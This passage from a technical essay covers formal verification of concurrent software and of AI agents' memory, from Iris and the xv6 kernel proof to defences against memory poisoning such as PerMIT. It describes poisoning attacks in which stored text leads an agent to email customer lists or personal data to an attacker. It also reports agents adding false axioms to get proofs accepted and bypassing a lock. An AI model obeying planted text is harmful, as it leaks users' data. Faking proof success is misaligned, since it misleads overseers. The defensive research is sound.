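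This check matters more when AI agents write the proofs. In a *TLAPS-Bench* run, an agent added a false statement as an assumption, from which any theorem follows. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report a similar case from their verification of an operating-system kernel. An agent could not prove that a function for creating files was correct, so it added an axiom. An automatic report of the theorem's axioms listed the addition. The function could not be proved correct because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel.

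`Print Assumptions` does not list mistakes in definitions. If `step` left out the timeout, or described a payment differently from how the software makes it, the list would still be empty.

### Ownership and locks

The budget has four actions, and the proof of each one had to consider its effect on every other agent. In a program with hundreds of functions, such checks become unmanageable. Concurrent separation logic avoids most of them by keeping track of which thread may touch which data. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that run concurrently.)

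Its basic formula, `x ↦ v`, means that location `x` holds the value `v` and that the thread whose proof contains this formula owns `x`, so no other thread may read or write it. The formula `P ∗ Q` means that `P` and `Q` hold for separate resources. Two threads can never both own `x`, so `x ↦ 1 ∗ x ↦ 2` is impossible.

This separation lets proofs about threads compose. If one thread runs safely when it owns `P`, and another runs safely when it owns `Q`, then both run safely together from `P ∗ Q`. Nobody has to examine their interleavings, because neither thread can change anything the other's proof depends on.

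Agents that share a memory do need to touch the same data, however. The logic handles this with shared invariants. A shared invariant owns some data on behalf of all threads, and a thread may use that data during a single indivisible step if it restores the invariant by the end of the step. A lock is the standard example. Kaashoek and Zeldovich define a simple one roughly as follows, where `l` is the location of the lock and `P` describes the data it guards:

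```
is_lock l P  :=  always:  there is a v such that
                 l ↦ v  ∗  ( (v = 0 ∗ P)  or  v = 1 )

acquire(l):   needs is_lock l P          gives P
release(l):   needs is_lock l P and P    gives nothing
```

When `l` holds 0, the lock is free and the invariant owns the guarded data. To acquire the lock, a thread writes 1 and reads the old value in one indivisible instruction. If the old value was 0, the thread takes `P` out of the invariant. If it was 1, another thread has `P`, and the first thread tries again.

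For the budget, `P` is "there are natural numbers `m` and `s` such that `memory ↦ m`, `spent ↦ s` and `m + s = 100`". The real system doesn't store `spent`, so the proof can keep it as *ghost state*, which exists only in specifications and proofs. A commit that tests the current amount then has this proof, with the facts available after each line on the right:

```
acquire(lock)                 memory ↦ m, spent ↦ s, m + s = 100
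if cost <= memory:            cost <= m
    memory = memory - cost    memory ↦ m - cost
    spent  = spent + cost     spent ↦ s + cost, total 100 again
release(lock)                 (both returned to the lock)
```

The total is wrong between the two assignments, but this is harmless because no other thread can read it then. The thread must restore the total before it can release the lock.

The lost update now appears as a line that nobody can prove. Suppose an agent reads 100 under the lock, releases it, runs its language model, and acquires the lock again. It still has the number 100, but it gave up `memory ↦ 100` when it released the lock, and the second `acquire` provides only some unknown `m`. Proving `memory = seen - cost` requires `seen = m`, which can't be derived from these facts. A test of the current amount or a version check can establish it, though the version check needs extra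 ghost state that records which amount belonged to which version.

Any number of threads can hold `is_lock` at once, so this one proof of the commit serves every agent.

The usual tool for such proofs is Iris, a framework for concurrent separation logic. Iris has been developed in Rocq for more than a decade, and *Iris in Lean* (De Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a reimplementation in Lean. The paper's example of a shared counter works much like the repaired budget. The program reads the number, writes back one more only if the stored number has not changed, and otherwise starts again. Most work with Iris concerns safety, but several projects have used it to prove liveness or noninterference, the property that changing hidden data cannot change what a protected part does.

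Iris also handles programs that coordinate without locks. *Verification of fine-grained concurrent OCaml 5 algorithms using separation logic* (Allain, 2025) uses the Rocq version to verify stacks, queues, a task scheduler and an algorithm that updates several memory locations in one indivisible operation. Many of these come from libraries that OCaml programmers use. The proofs assume that all threads see writes in one common order, which real processors do not always guarantee.

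A specification in this logic can be vacuously true in ways that are easy to miss. If a function's specification requires the caller to own the same location twice, no caller can meet that requirement, so any claim about the function's result is true. An *adequacy theorem* guards against this by converting the finished proof into a statement about the program's executions that doesn't mention ownership. The conversion works only if the starting state satisfies all the invariants together.

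### From Raft to a multicore kernel

In *Planning for change in a formal verification of the Raft consensus protocol* (2016), Woos, Wilcox, Anton and colleagues used Verdi, a Rocq framework for implementing and verifying distributed systems, to give the first formal proof that Raft's servers never apply different commands at the same position in their logs. They also proved that clients see linearizable behaviour, meaning that each operation appears to take effect at one instant between the request and the reply. The verified implementation is translated automatically into OCaml and runs on real networks.

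The Raft proof needed 90 invariants, compared with three extra clauses for the budget. Maintaining the invariants was the main difficulty, because proving one often meant strengthening others and repairing their proofs. The project's repository, *Verdi Raft*, includes vard, a fault-tolerant key-value store that can run on several servers, similar to the widely used etcd.

In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processor cores, uses many locks, and can switch processes in the middle of a kernel function. MachCSL, their extension of Iris, applies separation logic to the individual instructions of a RISC-V processor.

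The kernel theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. The machine starts switched off, with those bytes ready to load and a given disk image. The kernel maintains all its invariants in every execution of the formal machine, whatever the order of steps by eight cores, devices, interrupts and power failures. Programs therefore cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent after a crash. The formal machine also allows a core to read an out-of-date value, because real processors delay making writes visible to other cores.

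A second theorem covers what a user sees. If the user types `echo hello world`, the console can show only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem extends to combinations of commands and to files that survive a restart. For example, if a user writes "again" to a file, restarts the machine, and searches the file for the letter "a", the only normal output is "again".

Both are safety theorems, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it produces output. The final theorem does not include freedom from deadlock, but their specification of `acquire` lets a core take a lock only if that lock ranks above every lock the core already holds, which in practice prevents deadlock between the kernel's basic locks.

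The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, and two of them show how ownership works. In the first, a function changed a process's record of its parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof could not continue past that point because the field belonged to a different lock. In the second, user programs and the kernel's own messages both wrote to the console. Each route had a correct proof, but both proofs required ownership of the same output queue, which the adequacy theorem could not provide to both. On a real machine, the two routes could have overfilled the queue.

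The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel's source. AI agents wrote most of them during a project of 102 days. A reader doesn't have to trust most of those lines, because Rocq checks them. What remains is the trusted base:

- The definitions on which the final theorem depends. They take up about 4,600 lines, besides some 21,000 lines that describe the processor. RISC-V International publishes the processor description, and a tool translates it into Rocq.
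- Rocq's kernel and the command that lists axioms. The theorem uses three axioms, one a standard principle about functions and two from the processor description.
- The script that copies the bytes of the compiled kernel into Rocq.
- The match between the formal machine and real hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared them on 77 small test programs and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their formal disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected this and repaired the proofs.

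The C compiler is not on the list, because the theorem is about its output.

Definitions need the closest reading. At one stage, a crash-safety theorem in the project assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk image instead of the disk as the crash had left it. Rocq accepted the proof, which was correct but established nothing about recovery.

### What would carry over to an agent's memory service

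A service that stores agents' memories takes locks, updates records and recovers from crashes like any ordinary concurrent software, so the methods behind vard and xv6's file system apply to it directly. An engineer could prove that no update is lost, that a group of changes survives a crash completely or not at all, and that the budget's total stays correct for any number of agents.

Much depends on what the specification of a read guarantees. In xv6, a successful read of a file returns bytes that match the file's contents at one instant during the call, so a program never receives a mixture of two writers' data. But another program may change the file immediately afterwards, and an agent's language model may then work from the old contents for a minute. Looking up a file by its path guarantees even less, because the kernel goes through one directory at a time and other programs can rename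 or delete entries between steps. The same can happen after an agent searches a folder and before it opens what it found.

A proof about the store alone therefore doesn't prevent stale generation. The service also needs an operation that checks and writes in one indivisible step. One possible specification is that `commit(cost)` either reports success, in which case the stored amount was at least `cost` and fell by exactly `cost`, or reports refusal and changes nothing. The orchestration layer must route every payment through that operation.

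The part of the xv6 proof most relevant to language models covers unverified programs. It shows that every instruction such a program could execute either keeps it within its own memory or returns control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. A user can also run such a program in a sandbox that blocks the system calls for opening, creating and deleting files. The program may still print anything, including a fake command prompt, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the console until the next restart. But the program cannot change any file that was not already open when it started.

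A memory service can treat its callers in the same way. If every possible request preserves the invariant, the proof needs no assumption about what the language model writes. It does assume that the agents have no other route to the data. In xv6 the processor enforces this, because a program's memory map does not include the kernel. In an agent system, file permissions or a separate machine would have to enforce it. An agent with a command line and the database password could bypass the service, much as some of Cursor's agents updated the shared file without taking its lock.

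If the service holds several users' memories, its owner would also want a proof that one user's data cannot reach another user. The xv6 theorem does not cover noninterference properties like this one. Iris can express them, but they need a separate proof.

Correct results from a vector index are hard to specify. An engineer can require that every result was in the store at some instant during the search. The engineer can also require the exact nearest matches, although many indexes return approximate ones to save time. Neither requirement ensures that the retrieved text is relevant to the agent's task, because closeness in the index is only a proxy for relevance.

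## Limiting what stored text can cause an agent to do

A memory service can return the latest version of every record and still give an agent text that an attacker wrote. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent summarises the page in its own words and saves the summary. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups. The agent retrieves the summary and sends the list to the attacker.

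Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and it does not depend on timing. The sessions ran one after another, and nobody changed the note between the agent's reading it and acting, so a version check passes and the run is serializable. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list stale memory and poisoned memory as separate dangers and point out that filtering the current prompt fixes neither, because the bad text is already in the store.

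*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such attacks work on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant reads and stores. After 100 harmless sessions, the user mentions something sensitive, such as a tax return or an illness. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails the user's personal details to the attacker. A search program refined each attack email over up to 40 rounds, and the researchers tested the best version on cases not used in the search. Without defences, 80% to 100% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on how the assistant stored its memories, and 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini.

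### Noninterference and endorsement

To say exactly what a defence should guarantee, compare two runs, `r1` and `r2`, that differ only in the untrusted part of the memory. *Noninterference* holds if the agent acts identically in every such pair:

```
Trusted(r1) = Trusted(r2)  =>  Actions(r1) = Actions(r2)
```

`Trusted(r)` contains the trusted data at the start of the run, everything the user types, and the random numbers that the language model uses to pick its words. `Actions(r)` is the sequence of tool calls.

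In Louck's example, suppose the saved note in `r1` contains only the fact that backups run on Fridays, while in `r2` it also contains the attacker's instruction. The user asks the same question in both. The agent answers it in `r1` and emails the customer list in `r2`, so noninterference fails.

Noninterference compares two runs, so it is not an invariant of a single system. A model checker can still test it if the formal model contains two copies of the system side by side, because "both copies have acted identically so far" is an invariant of the pair.

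The strictest defence that Das and colleagues tested is designed to enforce noninterference. It marks a session as tainted once the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a memory saved in a tainted session, then blocks every tool that sends anything. Das and colleagues proved noninterference for the two sessions of their attack, and no attack succeeded. But the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it. The proof also holds only if the taint labels reach every check. When *PerMIT* reran this defence with the language model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two kinds of memory, because the email-search function recorded the taint in one object and the sending function checked another.

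Strict noninterference rules out ordinary requests too. A user who asks an agent to email a relative the dentist's number from a saved web page wants that page to affect the email. *Endorsement* allows such requests. A trusted party approves one exact untrusted value for a stated use, and the system then creates a trusted copy of it. This guarantee is weaker but more useful, because untrusted data can affect the agent's actions, but only through what the trusted party saw and decided.

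### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 apply these ideas to prompt injection, in which hostile text affects the agent during the same task that brought the text in. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, isolates planning from untrusted data and expresses the plan in a restricted form of Python. It checks whether each tool call is allowed given where its data came from. Ordinary permissions are too coarse for this, because an agent with permission to send email can also email stolen data.

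CaMeL enforces rules about information flow but comes with no proof that the enforcement is complete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of proving this to Python, whose dynamic types, exceptions and reflection (code that inspects and changes itself) make programs hard to analyse before they run. According to *PerMIT*, CaMeL's designers left formal verification for later.

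FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, develops the theory further, with a formal model of information flow and a noninterference result for trusted data. It can hide a tool's output from the main language model, or have a separate model inspect that output and answer in a fixed format. Some of its policies deliberately allow a bounded amount of influence, such as through a yes-or-no answer.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES focuses on memory that persists between sessions. In Louck's tests, a defence in their style that treated retrieved memory as trusted let through 84% of direct attacks, the same share as with no defence. *PerMIT* fairly objects that this result applies to the configuration Louck tested, not to every possible use of CaMeL or FIDES. A system that stored each piece of text with its origin could do better.

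### Binding authority to origin

Saving a label is not enough if an attacker can get rid of it. Louck identifies three ways to make hostile text look trustworthy:

- The agent paraphrases the text into a note of its own.
- A trusted tool receives the text as input and repeats it in its output.
- The attacker plants several copies, which appear to confirm one another.

Louck's remedy bases the authority of stored text on the channel it arrived through. A note that the agent derives from untrusted text is also untrusted, as is the output of any tool given untrusted input. Before a payment or similar action can use an untrusted value, two independent trusted sources must confirm the value, or the user must approve that exact action. Each approval is valid once, for a specific tool, value and amount.

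The TLA+ model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two sources. If the system uses a text's content or its recorded derivation to decide whether the agent may act on it, TLC finds a three-step violation: the attacker's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase. With Louck's rule, TLC finds no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

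To go beyond three slots, Louck uses an inductive invariant. TLC confirms that no single step breaks it, and a hand argument extends this to any number of slots and sessions. The argument relies on three facts about the model. New text enters only empty slots. Paraphrasing changes only the text and its recorded derivation, which the rule does not use. An action can occur only if the security condition holds. Louck claims a machine-checked inductive invariant, but not a fully mechanised proof for all sizes.

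The proof is short because the formal model defines paraphrasing as a step that keeps the origin label. A real orchestration layer has to work out which stored text influenced a note or a payment, which is the hardest part. Louck acknowledges that this requires tracking individual values when the agent's workings are hidden, and leaves full tracking to future work.

In tests with eight language models, the three disguises succeeded in 68% of runs without a defence and in none of the 576 runs with Louck's rule. The rule also permitted every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, the success rate rose to 67%. The rule does not stop untrusted text from slanting the agent's answers, because it restricts only actions.

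### How PerMIT separates reading from acting

PerMIT avoids having to trace what influenced the agent. It keeps untrusted text away from the language model that chooses the actions.

The *protected* language model plans the work and calls tools. The *quarantined* language model can read untrusted memory but cannot call tools. Everything a tool returns, including error messages, goes into untrusted memory, and the protected model receives only a fixed acknowledgement. The protected model refers to untrusted text through an *opaque handle*, a label such as h₁ that contains no information about the text.

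*PerMIT* defines seven memory operations:

| Operation | Effect | What the protected language model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `write` | Saves a note that it composed | An acknowledgement |
| `recall` | Looks up a stored item | The text if trusted, otherwise a handle |
| `fill` | Makes the quarantined language model search untrusted memory | A handle |
| `crystallize` | Makes the quarantined language model write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
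| `display` | Shows an item to the user | An acknowledgement |
| `confirm` | Asks the user to approve exact text for a named tool | The decision and, after approval, access to a trusted copy |
| `evict` | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

The handles follow the order of the operations, and a search returns the same handle whether or not it finds anything. If the protected language model received different handles for the two outcomes, an attacker could steer the model's next step by planting a page for the search to find.

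When the protected language model passes a handle to a tool, the *confirmation gate* shows the user the exact text the handle refers to, the text's source and the original request. The display, the user's decision and the tool call form one indivisible step, like the commit in the repaired budget, so that the text cannot change between the approval and the call.

An example simplified from the paper shows how this works. In both runs below, the user asks the agent to email Dr. Lee's number to `sis@example.com`. In run 1, the untrusted memory contains the number. In run 2, it contains an instruction to forward the user's files to an attacker.

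| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | What the protected language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| It searches memory with `fill` | The search finds "555-0100" | The search finds the attacker's instruction | Handle h₁ in both runs |
| It calls the email tool with h₁ as the message | The gate shows "555-0100" | The gate shows the instruction | Nothing yet |
| The user decides | The user accepts, and the email goes out | The user rejects, and nothing goes out | "Accept" in run 1, "reject" in run 2 |

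The protected language model makes the same two choices in both runs. It can behave differently only after the screen has shown the user something different. The recipient's address needs no confirmation, because the user typed it.

### The two theorems

The first theorem, Action Integrity, concerns individual runs. For every call `t(v1, ..., vn)` to a sensitive tool `t`, which is one that acts on the outside world, and for every argument `vi`:

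```
Typed(vi)  \/  Confirmed(vi, t)
```

This means that by the time of the call, the user had either typed that exact value or approved it for that exact tool. The proof is by induction over steps, like the one for the budget. A new untrusted item gives no authority, a note the agent composes gives none at sensitive tools, and only an accepting decision creates a confirmed copy.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs. They start with the same trusted memory and history, and they have the same typed input, random numbers, schedule and length. Their untrusted data may differ in any way:

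```
DT(r1) = DT(r2)  =>  Beh(r1) = Beh(r2)
```

`DT(r)` is the display transcript of run `r`, which records everything the gate and its previews showed the user and every decision the user made. `Beh(r)` is the protected language model's sequence of operations, tool calls and replies. If two runs have the same display transcript, the agent behaves identically in both. An attacker therefore cannot change the agent's behaviour without changing something on the user's screen.

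This proof also goes step by step. As long as the protected language model has received the same replies and uses the same random numbers in both runs, it chooses the same next operation. If that operation displays nothing, its reply does not depend on untrusted text. If it displays something, the equal transcripts guarantee the same decision and the same released text.

Both theorems hold for runs of any length and for any strategy that the protected language model may follow through the interface. A strategy here is any function from what the model has received so far, plus the random numbers, to its next operation. The theorems therefore hold even if the protected model is confused or hostile, and the quarantined model may be hostile too. Reasoning Integrity is a property of pairs of runs, which Louck's invariant does not cover, so the invariant could not establish it even if it were fully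 mechanised.

### What the theorems leave open

The gate checks that the user has approved a value but not that the value is correct, so if a web page lists the wrong number and the user accepts it, the agent sends the wrong number. The theorem also doesn't restrict which tool the agent calls or how it combines approved values. The protected language model could therefore send the right number to the wrong address if the user had typed both addresses.

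An approval stays valid after it is used, and it covers a value and a tool but not a whole transaction. If the user approves an account number for a payment tool, the agent can later pay that account again for a different purpose, with any amount the user has typed or approved for the tool. Louck's single-use approvals prevent this but interrupt the user more often.

Confidentiality has a similar gap. Tools that only fetch data, such as a web search, accept any text that the protected language model can read. After the user approves a secret for one purpose, the agent could then include it in a search query. An optional stricter rule in PerMIT closes this gap by also requiring approval for each of these tools.

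Both theorems assume that the display is faithful. A gate that cut off the end of a long message would let the user approve text they had not seen. Action Integrity also assumes that the user accepts a value only when they intend that tool to use it. A second language model can take the user's place at the gate, but the theorem does not show that its decisions are good.

The Lean proofs cover only the single-user part of PerMIT. Within that part, the proofs that connect operations on whole collections to the rest of the system have been done only on paper, not in Lean.

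### Testing PerMIT on Trojan Hippo

The researchers replaced the benchmark's memory with PerMIT and stored each attack email as untrusted text. In a later session, they let the agent work normally. They also tried passing the attacker's address directly to the email tool, so that the test did not depend on the agent being deceived by the email. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, followed by a score for usefulness on harmless tasks. The score is a harmonic mean over seven kinds of task, so it falls to zero if the agent fails one kind completely.

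| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with memories in a vector index | 0 / 82 | 10 / 67 | 80 / 54 | 20 / 99 |
| Tainted sessions cannot send, same memory | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0 / 96 | 10 / 91 | 10 / 90 | 0 / 86 |
| PerMIT, gate always decides correctly | 0 / 96 | 0 / 91 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 86 |
| PerMIT, the agent's own language model decides | 0 / 90 | 0 / 87 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 79 |
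| PerMIT, the small language model Qwen-3.5-4B decides | 0 / 77 | 0 / 78 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 80 |

The agent remained far more useful with PerMIT than with the ban on sending, but the zero attack success rates are weaker evidence about the gate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without any defence, and at most 10% of attacks succeeded even with a gate that accepted everything, so few attacks can have required a correct rejection to stop them. A determined attacker would also refine the attack emails against the language models guarding the gate, which the researchers did not do.

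Wrong rejections account for most of the lost usefulness. When the agent's own language model made the decision, it refused 9% to 14% of legitimate values. When Qwen-3.5-4B decided instead, for an agent running Kimi K2.5, it refused 32%. Harmless tasks triggered the gate about once each. The researchers did not measure how much time these decisions would take a person, or how soon a person would start accepting values without reading them.

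### Sharing approved memories

PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that new users do not have to check items that many others have checked. In the tested configuration, an item becomes available to everyone after ten users approve it. A rejection freezes the item and sends it to a panel of up to 31 reviewers, and the item is restored if 20 of them accept it.

Suppose the attacker controls two of the identities, one of which can sit on the panel, and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned item with probability 0.6. The item can get through without a rejection only if at least eight honest reviewers all miss it, which has probability 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. It can get through the panel only if at least 19 of 30 honest members accept it, which has probability 0.83%. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most about 0.9% per attempt.

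The researchers tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Communities of up to 90 agents worked through telecom problems, wrote down what they learned and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers also submitted 12 planted instructions, none of which became available to everyone. New agents then attempted 24 unfamiliar tasks, twice each. With entries from 90 agents, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 for Kimi K2.5, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 for GLM-5. In banking tasks, where agents could already look up what they needed, shared memory made no detectable difference.

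These gains come from sharing rather than from the review process, because agents that received all the entries without the community filter scored higher, at 0.88, 0.90 and 1.00 respectively. The filter apparently reduces usefulness somewhat in exchange for protection, but 12 planted instructions are too few to measure that protection well.

The 0.9% limit also holds only if each reviewer catches 60% of the poisoned items that others have missed. In each τ²-bench community, a single family of language models wrote, checked and reviewed every entry, so text that deceived one reviewer could well have deceived the rest. *PerMIT* found in simulations that such shared errors raise the risk, and recommends drawing reviewers from different language models and users.

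## Whether the formal model matches the running code

Two agents can overspend again if a programmer implements the repaired budget's `Commit` as two database calls, one to check the version and one to write. The proof of `WithinBudget` is still correct, but it applies only to the module, which doesn't allow the check and the write to be separate steps.

Running code often differs from its formal model. Researchers proved years ago that the Raft protocol keeps servers' logs consistent. But Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that Antithesis, a company that tests distributed software, found bugs in every implementation it tested. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) explains that many programmers depart from the protocol's assumptions, redesign parts of it for speed, or add unverified features.

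*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example from ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate. To run faster, ZooKeeper's code implements one indivisible action in the protocol as several concurrent operations. Checking a specification of the protocol alone can't reveal a bug that depends on how those operations interleave.

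Engineers can test for differences between the formal model and the running code by replaying the model's counterexamples on the software or checking the software's logs against the model. They can also prove that the code refines the specification, or generate the code from verified definitions.

### Replaying counterexamples

An engineer can replay the steps of a TLC counterexample on the real software. *AgentRFC* and *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, two papers with the same lead author, apply this method to five protocols that connect agents to tools, to code editors and to one another. For each piece of software, the researchers hand-wrote an adapter that turns TLA+ actions into calls. The replay program makes these calls in order and checks whether the software violates the same property as the model.

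One of the invariants requires that closing a session also revokes its credentials:

```
session_state[s] = "CLOSED" => credentials[s] = "REVOKED"
```

In the formal model of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), TLC finds a run with no attacker in which a session's credential stays valid after the session closes. Tests of MCP's reference toolkit confirmed the fault.

| | *AgentRFC* | *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* |
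|---|---|---|
| Violations in single protocols | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on real software | 42 | 80 |
| Formal models that combine protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Violated properties in those combinations | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

The second paper, which gives the fuller account of what reproduced, reports an overall count of 12 violations confirmed by tests, out of 35. Its results for individual protocols list some further confirmations, so 12 may be too low. For MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another, 9 of 10 findings reproduced. The other finding concerned whether MCP fails safely when something is wrong with a session. The session code has the gap that TLC found, but the HTTP layer beneath it compensates.

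Most of the 35 violations occur because the invariant requires a protection that the protocols do not guarantee, so they are not bugs in the ordinary sense. A2A, for instance, sets no limit on how far an agent may pass on the authority it receives. MCP shows a clearer failure. Its specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but when the researchers sent five hostile texts through the toolkit, all came out unchanged.

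The evidence for combined protocols is weaker. In one counterexample, hostile output from an MCP tool passes through a bridge program into A2A, where an agent gains more authority than anyone granted it. The researchers found this counterexample in the formal model but did not reproduce it on real software. Their nine tests of combinations covered chains of MCP servers, and MCP together with a protocol for coding agents. In four of these tests, they inspected the source code instead of running it.

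A successful replay proves that the software can misbehave in one particular way, but a failed replay may only mean that the adapter is wrong. Replaying also can't find behaviour that the code has and the formal model lacks. For example, TLC reports no violation in the repaired budget module, so there is nothing to replay on the program with two database calls, and replaying does not reveal the program's fault.

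### Trace validation

Trace validation starts from the software instead. An engineer adds logging statements where the code changes the state, runs the software, and uses TLC to check whether the specification allows a behaviour that matches the log. In a GitHub discussion, developers of the key-value store etcd describe logging events such as a server becoming leader or sending entries to other servers.

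Suppose the program with two database calls produces this log, which records the memory and the version after each event:

| Line | Event | `memory` | `version` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | B reads | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | A commits | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | B commits | 50 | 2 |

To check it, the engineer adds a variable `i`, which holds the number of the next line to match, and replaces `Next` with this formula:

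```
TraceNext ==
  \/ \E a \in Agents : Generate(a) /\ UNCHANGED i
  \/ /\ i <= Len(Log)
     /\ LET e == Log[i] IN
          /\ \/ e.event = "read"   /\ Read(e.agent)
             \/ e.event = "commit" /\ Commit(e.agent)
          /\ memory'  = e.memory
          /\ version' = e.version
     /\ i' = i + 1
```

`LET` names the current log entry `e`. Every read or commit must now match the next line of the log. The program did not log the language model's choices, so a `Generate` step uses no log line, and TLC tries all 101 possible costs. For A's commit, only a cost of 60 leads to the recorded amount of 40.

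A log passes if TLC can reach its end. Here TLC matches the first three lines but not the fourth. B read the memory at version 0 and the version is now 1, so the specification requires B's commit to fail, which would leave 40 in memory. The mismatch reveals the fault, which replaying could not find.

Since one matching behaviour is enough, TLC can search depth first, following one path as far as it goes before trying others, instead of breadth first. This is much faster when the log omits many values. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025), on a Microsoft platform for applications that several organisations share, reports that one kind of log took an hour to check breadth first and less than a second depth first.

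A mismatch doesn't show whether the code, the specification or a logging statement is wrong. In the etcd discussion, a developer argues that the code is probably wrong if TLC has already checked the specification. This inference is weak because a specification can satisfy all its invariants and still describe the code incorrectly.

A passing log shows only that this run followed the specification. If the two agents' operations never overlap during testing, the faulty budget program produces only valid logs. A specification can also be too permissive. If `Next` allowed the memory to change to any value at any time, every log would pass. Model checking rejects specifications that permit unsafe states, and TLC would find violations of `WithinBudget` in this one. Trace validation rejects specifications that are too narrow for the code, so the two checks work best together.

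The Antithesis project combined these checks with proof. In November 2026, Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne reported on two production Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. The language model Claude Fable 5.2 inferred a TLA+ specification from each library's code. Padhye and Wayne told it which features to include and reviewed the safety properties themselves. They then alternated between model checking, test runs with trace validation, and proof attempts. Each of these exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the specifications.

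Work on the specifications stopped when they were provable and every test run conformed to them. The proofs establish Raft's main safety properties, including that no term has two leaders and that servers never apply different commands at the same position in the log. The specifications also cover features that the original protocol lacks or handles differently, such as etcd's method of changing which servers belong to the group.

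These results apply to the corrected designs, with the features the specifications include. The proof covers every behaviour of the specification, but the evidence that the libraries follow it comes from test runs, so a library could depart from its specification in a situation that no test produced.

Validating traces from live systems is one way to cover more situations. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a tool at the monitoring company Datadog that continuously compares production behaviour with TLA+ specifications. The tool found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

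### Refinement

A refinement proof covers all runs of the detailed system, including those that nobody has tried. It uses a function `f` that turns each state of the detailed system into a state of the specification. The proof must establish two conditions, which together make up the simulation condition:

```
InitD(s)                     =>  Init(f(s))
Reachable(s) /\ StepD(s, t)  =>  Next(f(s), f(t))  \/  f(s) = f(t)
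```

`InitD` and `StepD` describe the detailed system's starting states and steps. The first condition requires the detailed system to start where the specification does. The second requires each later step to correspond either to a step of the specification or to no change in the specification's state. By induction, every behaviour of the detailed system corresponds to one that the specification allows. In practice, an inductive invariant replaces `Reachable`.

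For example, a data store might keep each amount together with its version in its own record, with a pointer to the current record. To commit, an agent first writes a draft record with the new amount. The store then checks, in one indivisible operation, whether the pointer still leads to the record the agent originally read and, if so, moves the pointer to the draft. Otherwise, the store rejects the commit.

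The function `f` takes `memory` and `version` from the record at the pointer and ignores the drafts. An agent that has written a draft counts as still ready to commit. Suppose A and B have both read 100, and their language models have picked 60 and 50:

| Step of the data store | Current record | Corresponding step of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A writes a draft of 40 | 100, version 0 | None |
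| B writes a draft of 50 | 100, version 0 | None |
| The store moves the pointer to A's draft | 40, version 1 | `Commit(A)` succeeds |
| The store refuses B | 40, version 1 | `Commit(B)` fails |

Each commit takes two steps in the store and one in the specification, but every step in the store either matches a step in the specification or counts as a stuttering step. The argument also depends on the store never reusing a record that an agent might still remember, for the same reason that a version number must not return to 0.

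The program that checks the version in one call and writes in another has no suitable `f`. If it had one that left `spent` unchanged, it would inherit the invariant `WithinBudget` from the specification, but it can spend 110 dollars, which violates that invariant.

The proof is worthless if `f` doesn't return the real amounts, so someone has to read `f` and check that it does. For example, a function that mapped every state to the specification's starting state would satisfy both conditions, because nothing would ever appear to change. A data store that does nothing also satisfies both conditions, so liveness needs a separate proof.

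`StepD` must describe what the program does. The strongest option is to derive it from the meaning of the program's instructions, as in the proof about the compiled bytes of the xv6 kernel. Khan also reasons about code, proving that his Rust detectors match his definitions of the faults. However, Antithesis considers it not yet feasible to reason about production distributed systems at the level of machine instructions or programming languages. It notes that two recent AI verification systems, OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code, handle only single-threaded code.

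In *Trace Validation for TLA+*, Merz (2025) explains that TLA+ specifications and distributed programs differ greatly in their level of detail and in what counts as one step. He calls refinement proofs between them "tedious, if possible at all", and uses trace validation instead.

### Extraction from Rocq

Extraction removes the need to write the program separately. The engineer defines functions in Rocq, proves theorems about them, and uses a tool to translate the functions into an ordinary programming language. The resulting code does not include the proofs. Vard, the key-value store built on the Raft proof, was produced this way.

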